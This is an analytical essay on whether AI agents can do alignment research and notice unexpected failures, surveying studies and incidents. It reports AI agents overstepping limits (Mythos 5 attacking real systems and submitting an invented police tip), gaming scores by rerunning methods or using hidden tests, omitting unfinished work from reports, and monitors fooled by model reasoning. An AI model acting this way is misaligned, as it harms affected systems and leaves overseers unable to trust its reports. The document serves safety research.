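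The case also shows the limits of a list written in advance. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not forbidden filling in ordinary forms. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Such a check would cover the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic now knows about.

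### The argument from unnamed failures

These cases suggest an argument for unprompted noticing in safety research:

1. A test written in advance measures a failure that somebody has named, in conditions that somebody has thought to set up.
2. Some serious failures had no name when they first appeared, or arose in conditions that nobody had set up.
3. The first sign of such a failure is therefore likely to be an anomaly in data that somebody collected for another purpose.
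4. A researcher who reports only on the question asked will leave that anomaly out.

The first step needs a qualification, because a broad test can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. An evaluator doesn't need the concept of emergent misalignment to see that an answer praising the Nazis is bad. If researchers had routinely asked every retrained model open-ended questions, they would probably have discovered the misalignment in the one trained on insecure code. But before the discovery, nobody had much reason to test a model this way when its extra training consisted of code.

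The second step is stronger for unexpected conditions than for unnamed behaviour:

| Case | What researchers already knew to look for | What they had not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Deception and malicious advice | That training on insecure code could cause them |
| Break-ins | Recklessness and biased reasoning | An exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution |
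| False police tip | Logins, purchases and destructive submissions | An invented statement in an ordinary form |

A longer list of bad behaviours would therefore have helped only in the third case. In the first two, researchers could have recognised the behaviour but did not know when it would occur. There are far more combinations of training data, instructions and tools than anyone can test, so these cases support the argument well, even though few of the behaviours were new.

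The last step applies to an individual researcher but not necessarily to the whole field. If one person reports only on the question asked, another can reread the data and find what the first left out. That safeguard would weaken if agents produced far more traces than people could read and each agent reported only on its own question.

### When two measurements disagree

Noticing an anomaly doesn't help much if the researcher then explains it badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem with readers in the comments under his essay on automating alignment research. One commenter had looked up how long neurons take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds.

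The commenter imagined a strictly empirical researcher trying to resolve the conflict. She suspects a mistake and repeats both experiments, but gets the same two figures. She tries other methods, and most give about 10 milliseconds. Since the 1-millisecond result keeps recurring, she concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method. She doesn't consider that one experiment may have measured something else. The commenter thinks it did, because the chemical can leave the gap between two neurons before a neuron has reabsorbed it. An experimenter who assumed that the two events were the same, perhaps without ever stating the assumption, would get a repeatable figure for the wrong quantity.

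Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science requires this kind of thinking, but argued that once a human or an AI suggests that the two experiments measure different things, others can test the suggestion. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles biology or physics, partly because companies will want AI systems that do such science well. He worries more about research that resembles philosophy, where experiments and formal proofs can't settle much.

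The commenter replied that people can check only the problems an AI system reports. A reader can usually judge whether the system is right that a paper lacks a particular idea, but can't verify that nothing is missing when the system answers that the paper looks good. The commenter had already seen language models approve an analysis without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

The value of such an approval depends on how many flaws the reviewer catches. Suppose that 30% of papers have a hidden flaw, and that an AI reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones:

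| Share of flawed papers that the reviewer catches | Chance that an approved paper is flawed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% |

The approval in the first row gives the reader no new information, because the reader already knew that 30% of papers were flawed. All three reviewers would write the same approving sentence, so a reader needs another source for their detection rates, such as tests on papers with planted flaws.

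Carlsmith answered that researchers in every field will have to get AI systems to volunteer good ideas, and asked why this should be harder in alignment than in other work, such as designing better models. The commenter largely accepted this point. Another commenter suggested it could be harder because alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, whereas companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue and can try again after a failure. If so, a flaw in alignment research could go unnoticed for longer.

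Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins is a real example of researchers questioning a measure. In July, the company concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The researchers later edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its trace. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements and actions therefore suggested different beliefs. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

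An AI reader can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. An automated researcher that treated written reasoning as a direct measure of a model's beliefs could repeat this error across thousands of traces and get consistent results.

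### The case for planned tests and large searches

Much valuable safety work is well-specified measurement, and some failures are almost impossible to notice any other way. Evans told Qureshi about a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower probabilities if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned investing in Google or OpenAI. Each answer could look reasonable by itself, so the bias appears only when someone compares answers to several versions of the question. An agent could do that without being good at noticing surprises.

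Planned tests also show whether a known problem is getting better. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Chance observations could not have produced this comparison. The figures may not carry over to real systems, however, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

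People are also a weak standard for comparison. About nine in ten of the World Bank applicants left the 99s in their data, and Anthropic had the trace of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone found it. AI systems can at least read far more than people can. In its large scan, Anthropic first searched the 481 million traces for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged traces, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

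Such a search could still be useful despite false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those traces, a small team could check the roughly 920 false reports along with the seven runs that made up the four incidents.

A fresh copy of a model may also notice what a working agent explains away. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the break-in without the rest of the trace. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Posit's researchers found something similar with plots of altered diamond data, which a second copy of a model described correctly when the main model didn't.

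Anthropic designed the scan after learning of the break-ins and set it to look for internet access. It found all four incidents again, which is a useful check on the method but doesn't show that a large search can find failures nobody has thought of.

Famous cases alone can't show that safety research depends heavily on unexpected findings, because they are selected for being memorable. Anyone making this claim could choose important safety results by a fixed rule, such as all papers above a certain number of citations, and check how the researchers first came upon each one. They would also have to show that planned work would have taken much longer to reach the same results. Someone testing a retrained model before release, for example, might have found emergent misalignment within months anyway.

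People who want to rely on planned tests and large searches need to show that a search can find a failure it was not designed to find. Anthropic could test this by telling an agent to report anything odd in the company's traces up to July 2026, without mentioning internet access or web forms. It could count how many of the break-ins and other known incidents the agent reported, and how many false alarms it raised. The agent's training data would have to end before Anthropic published the incidents, since otherwise the agent might recognise them.

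## Tests of AI systems doing safety research

An AI system can make progress on a safety problem without noticing anything unexpected if researchers have already named the problem and built a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

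For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, devised a way to retrain a small open model, and submitted the retrained model to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. Chen and colleagues had chosen three to five benchmarks for each failure in advance. On each one, they measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

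$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after retraining} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 85% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does poorly on one of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% using an ordinary average.

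According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each writing down ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans' ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

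In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds for future models, companies could use each model to help align the next, at least against failures they can measure.

### What the agents did not have to notice

Chen and colleagues told the agents what was wrong with each model and gave them scores that showed whether the model was improving. An agent could succeed by making changes that raised the score, without noticing that any answer was strange. It also didn't need an original idea. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

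Retraining can also have effects unrelated to its target, as emergent misalignment showed. A method that fixed sycophancy but made the model dishonest about medicine could pass every sycophancy benchmark, as well as the checks on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions that Chen and colleagues used to reject harmful methods. They also tested the best methods in simulated conversations, but mainly for the failure each method was meant to fix. In the Opus 4.8 test, the agent had to avoid worsening any of the ten failures, which is a broader check but still covers only failures listed in advance.

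Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, in which case the agents would have no score to improve. The blog version of their work is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the result better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

One of their suggestions is to train a model to forecast unfamiliar failures. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a simpler version of this skill with more than 5,000 questions about whether a particular dataset will cause a particular failure. The questions cover only 16 failures, all of which the researchers had already named. The paper reports that leading models are "not naturally good" at answering these questions.

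### A search for unexpected side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a tool that needs no list of failures. It compares a model before and after a change, in these steps:

1. The software sorts a large set of prompts into groups with similar topics, and both versions of the model answer every prompt.
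2. It divides the prompts in each group into two parts.
3. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and proposes a difference between the two versions.
4. Another language model receives this proposal and single answers from the second part, without knowing which version wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other.
5. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two versions better than chance would.
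6. The software corrects for the number of proposals it has tested, and a language model summarises those that remain.

The grouping matters most when a change affects only one topic. Suppose, as in the earlier seafood example, that only 20 of 10,000 answers are harmful, all of them among the 50 about the sea. A random sample of 20 answers would have a 96% chance of containing none of the harmful ones. If the software puts the sea prompts in their own group, a sample of 20 answers from that group would contain about 8 harmful ones, which a reader would be very likely to notice.

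The second part of the data guards against false alarms. A comparison of 20 pairs of answers can always turn up some difference, such as one version mentioning animals more often. If the difference was a coincidence, it should disappear on new prompts, and the scores will be no better than guessing. The test also limits the influence of the model's prior, which might lead it to propose without good evidence that retraining made the answers more cautious. That proposal will score better than guessing only if it helps another model tell the two versions apart from their answers alone.

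The final correction is necessary because even useless proposals sometimes pass a test. With 135 of them and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts the first *k* proposals. If only one of the 135 passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004. The procedure is designed so that, on average, at most 5% of the accepted differences are false, or about two in a list of 40.

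Pope and colleagues first tested the tool on planted differences. They instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, and searched for the persona using prompts that were deliberately about other subjects. The tool identified the persona in every run, though only 65% of the prompt groups led to the right description. The others mostly led to vaguer, related descriptions.

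They then examined three real changes to older open models. The table gives the average number of differences that passed the test for each set of prompts.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 groups) | Sentence completions about people and groups (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Rewriting ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
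| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The most surprising results came from the model with ten rewritten facts. Its answers often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten facts was about Albania's capital, Tirana. The model was also more willing to justify harm and deception, though a standard test that looked only at yes-or-no answers had found almost no change in its values.

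Removing a model's knowledge of Harry Potter made it more likely to leave sentences unfinished or get facts wrong. The personality prompts produced 135 proposed differences for this model, and none was confirmed when tested on new answers. These rejections are good evidence that the tool doesn't approve whatever the first model proposes, though some of the rejected differences may have been real but too small to confirm.

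A proposed difference can pass and still be partly wrong, because proposals often combine several claims and one true claim may be enough to tell the versions apart. The tool also examines typical answers to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and those that develop over a conversation. For example, it will not find a model that is dangerous only at sea if none of the prompts mention the sea.

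Each proposal costs about nine cents to generate and test, so all 200 groups in the table would cost roughly $18. At that price, a laboratory could run the tool on every method it was seriously considering, including those from automated researchers, so these agents would not have to notice the side effects themselves. But the tool is told to look for differences and needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, so it doesn't replace a researcher who spots something odd in other data.

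### No direct test of noticing in safety data

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent doing one safety task will report an unrelated anomaly in the data. In the nearest test, agents were told to search for something hidden. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An agent running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

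The agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Other tools produced useful clues that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or didn't turn them into a hypothesis. An agent with these weaknesses would probably also struggle to notice a problem it hadn't been asked about, but a newer and larger model might do much better. The score also doesn't penalize the agent for its nine or more wrong guesses.

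*Tampered ML* (2026) is closer to everyday research. It plants flaws in published machine-learning experiments, such as tuning a model on the data meant for its final test, to see whether other models can detect them. Here too, the models are looking for a known kind of problem.

Outside safety work, developers have reported their own research agents both noticing anomalies and missing them. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), agents trying to improve benchmark scores reported that a checking program crashed because somebody had left blanks in it, and that two supposedly different benchmark files were identical, though nobody had assigned them to audit the set-up. In a robotics experiment described in *Agon* (2026), the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, but the system reported every attempt as normal. Its agents also accepted videos in which objects floated and grippers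 closed on empty air. These examples show that agents can do either, but not how often.

### Check-ins during automated research

The alignment team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact has studied what agents do during longer safety projects. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results to a shared leaderboard. For "check-ins", the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then scored the answer and the agent's behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the measured score) to 100 (pursuing what the researcher wanted).

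In the first of three case studies, agents had to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another was using the supposedly hidden test to guide its changes. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance.

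An agent can raise a noisy score by rerunning the same method and keeping the best result. If a method averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 20 runs will average about 69. Chen and colleagues searched 1,601 of their agents' attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in this way. These agents noticed a flaw in the measurement but exploited it instead of reporting it.

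The second case study turned out better. The agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that later training would not remove. They quickly reached the highest possible score, recognised that the test was too easy, and built harder ones. A repeat run went much the same way. Arcadia's team considers this by far its most successful project, and suspects that the agents did good research because they no longer had a score to maximise. The agents also followed up on their result without being prompted, although a perfect score is much easier to notice than a strange pattern in a table.

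In the third, agents had to argue that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and an AI judge scored their essay. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to get a lucky score. The researcher dismissed a repeat run as worthless too, but this time check-ins uncovered some real work. One agent had restarted without its earlier history and begun to collect data from an online forum, but it returned to chasing the score after losing first place.

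The researchers' expectations were therefore wrong in both directions. Arcadia's team points out that someone who already has an impression of a run tends to ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. Regular check-ins reduce this confirmation bias because every agent gets the same questions.

The answers may still be misleading. One reader of the case studies objected that a reply to a direct question is weak evidence, because the model adapts its reply to the person asking. One question, about whether the agent would behave differently without competition, may suggest that something is wrong. The reader proposed comparing the answers with the hundreds of submissions and looking most closely at where they differ.

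### Problems that agents leave out of their reports

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often skipped difficult parts and reported that they had finished. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small project that included reproducing a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

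When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not. This suggests that the model had noticed the omissions but not reported them. But the question may have prompted the model to check its work for the first time, and Greenblatt says it is unclear whether the model was aware of the omissions while writing its report.

A second copy of the model can review the work, but it has weaknesses of its own:

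- It is much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells it what kind to look for.
- A persuasive report can convince it that the first model achieved something it didn't, occasionally even when its instructions described the exact kind of cheating involved.
- When an agent chooses its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a milder review.

The first weakness matters most for anomalies, which a user can't describe in advance.

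Greenblatt suspects that training rewards models for appearing to succeed, especially where graders can't easily check the work. An agent trained this way could learn to leave out an odd result that makes its work look unfinished. His account can't show how common the problem is, because it describes one expert's experience and he admits that he uses models in unusually demanding ways.

It also describes models that are now several generations old. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. There was already some improvement in the October 2026 test on open research problems, where GPT-6 Astra's papers contradicted its own records far less often than Claude Opus 4.8's did.

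### Judging which research is worth doing

After noticing an anomaly, a researcher has to decide whether it deserves weeks of work. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests the related skill of choosing between proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

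Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Through the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations about how an experiment would turn out. For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time.

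Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. If all 19 had guessed, the chance of at least one doing this well would be about 50%. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it reasoned longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. The other models' results were consistent with guessing.

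Models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they and the researchers had both been instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, although they could measure this on only 18 pairs. The same bias would make models worse at deciding whether to pursue an anomaly, because an unexpected result usually doesn't answer the question the researcher started with.

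*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests whether models can plan the next experiments by giving them the main finding of a safety paper and up to 64 attempts to guess the hidden follow-up experiments. Between them, seven models guessed all eight experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another, which came from the group that discovered emergent misalignment. Five of those seven experiments concerned a single training technique, but revealing one of the five didn't make models much more likely to guess the others. A critic pointed out that the test covers only four papers and that researchers can often justify several different next steps, so a model that proposes a different experiment from the original team hasn't necessarily made a worse choice.

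### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The researchers' initial disagreement in TASTE illustrates a problem central to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argue that much alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable one.

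They ask what happens when developers train research agents to win human approval. Suppose that 1,000 reports contain 100 arithmetic errors and 100 experiments that measure the wrong thing, and that reviewers catch 90% of the first and 10% of the second:

| | Errors in the reports | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: arithmetic | 100 | 90 | 10 |
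| Before training: wrong measurement | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After training removes the arithmetic errors | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The number of errors that get past reviewers has fallen only from 100 to 90, though the research seems ten times as reliable because reviewers now catch 10 errors instead of 100. The 90 they miss are all of a kind they rarely catch. An anomaly left out of a report is one example, since a reviewer who reads only the report has no sign that anything is missing.

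Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that people will overlook. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They may also produce more research than people can review carefully, and eventually arguments that people can't follow.

Even sound papers can mislead when their results are combined, because they may share an untested assumption. Suppose each of ten papers, on its own, would double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds near 2 to 1. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, so they may all overlook the same anomaly, and their agreement would then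 be falsely reassuring.

The argument is plausible but mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of current models cheating and overselling their work, and acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They don't measure whether training moves errors towards reviewers' blind spots. They propose an experiment that would help, in which one agent hides errors in a collection of papers and people search for them with the help of other agents.

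Their conclusion also depends on the claim that alignment researchers can't rely on later events to expose mistakes, because one of those events might be the release of a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the institute, makes the same point. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work, and argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automating experimental work would also help with conceptual work.

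Readers of a summary of Bowkis and colleagues' paper raised three further objections. One was that people will discount AI research they know to be unreliable. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems right for errors that people expect, but discounting would protect them less if visible errors became rarer and they started to trust the work more, as the example above suggests they might.

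An engineer who tests physical AI systems, such as robots, thought that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper implies. Engineers can measure which situations they have tested, and they have established ways to find types of situation they missed. Once they find a new type of failure, they can add an ordinary check for it. The engineer accepted that this can never prove a list complete and doesn't solve the problem of papers that share assumptions.

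The third reader thought the paper had understated the difficulty by treating research as repeatedly improving results on a fixed set of tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, analysts priced mortgage investments with correlations estimated from years in which house prices had only risen. Finding the mistake required questioning whether those years were a suitable guide, not analysing the same data more carefully. The reader wanted automated researchers to be able to reframe a problem in this way, and asked how the proposed research programmes would make room for chance discoveries.
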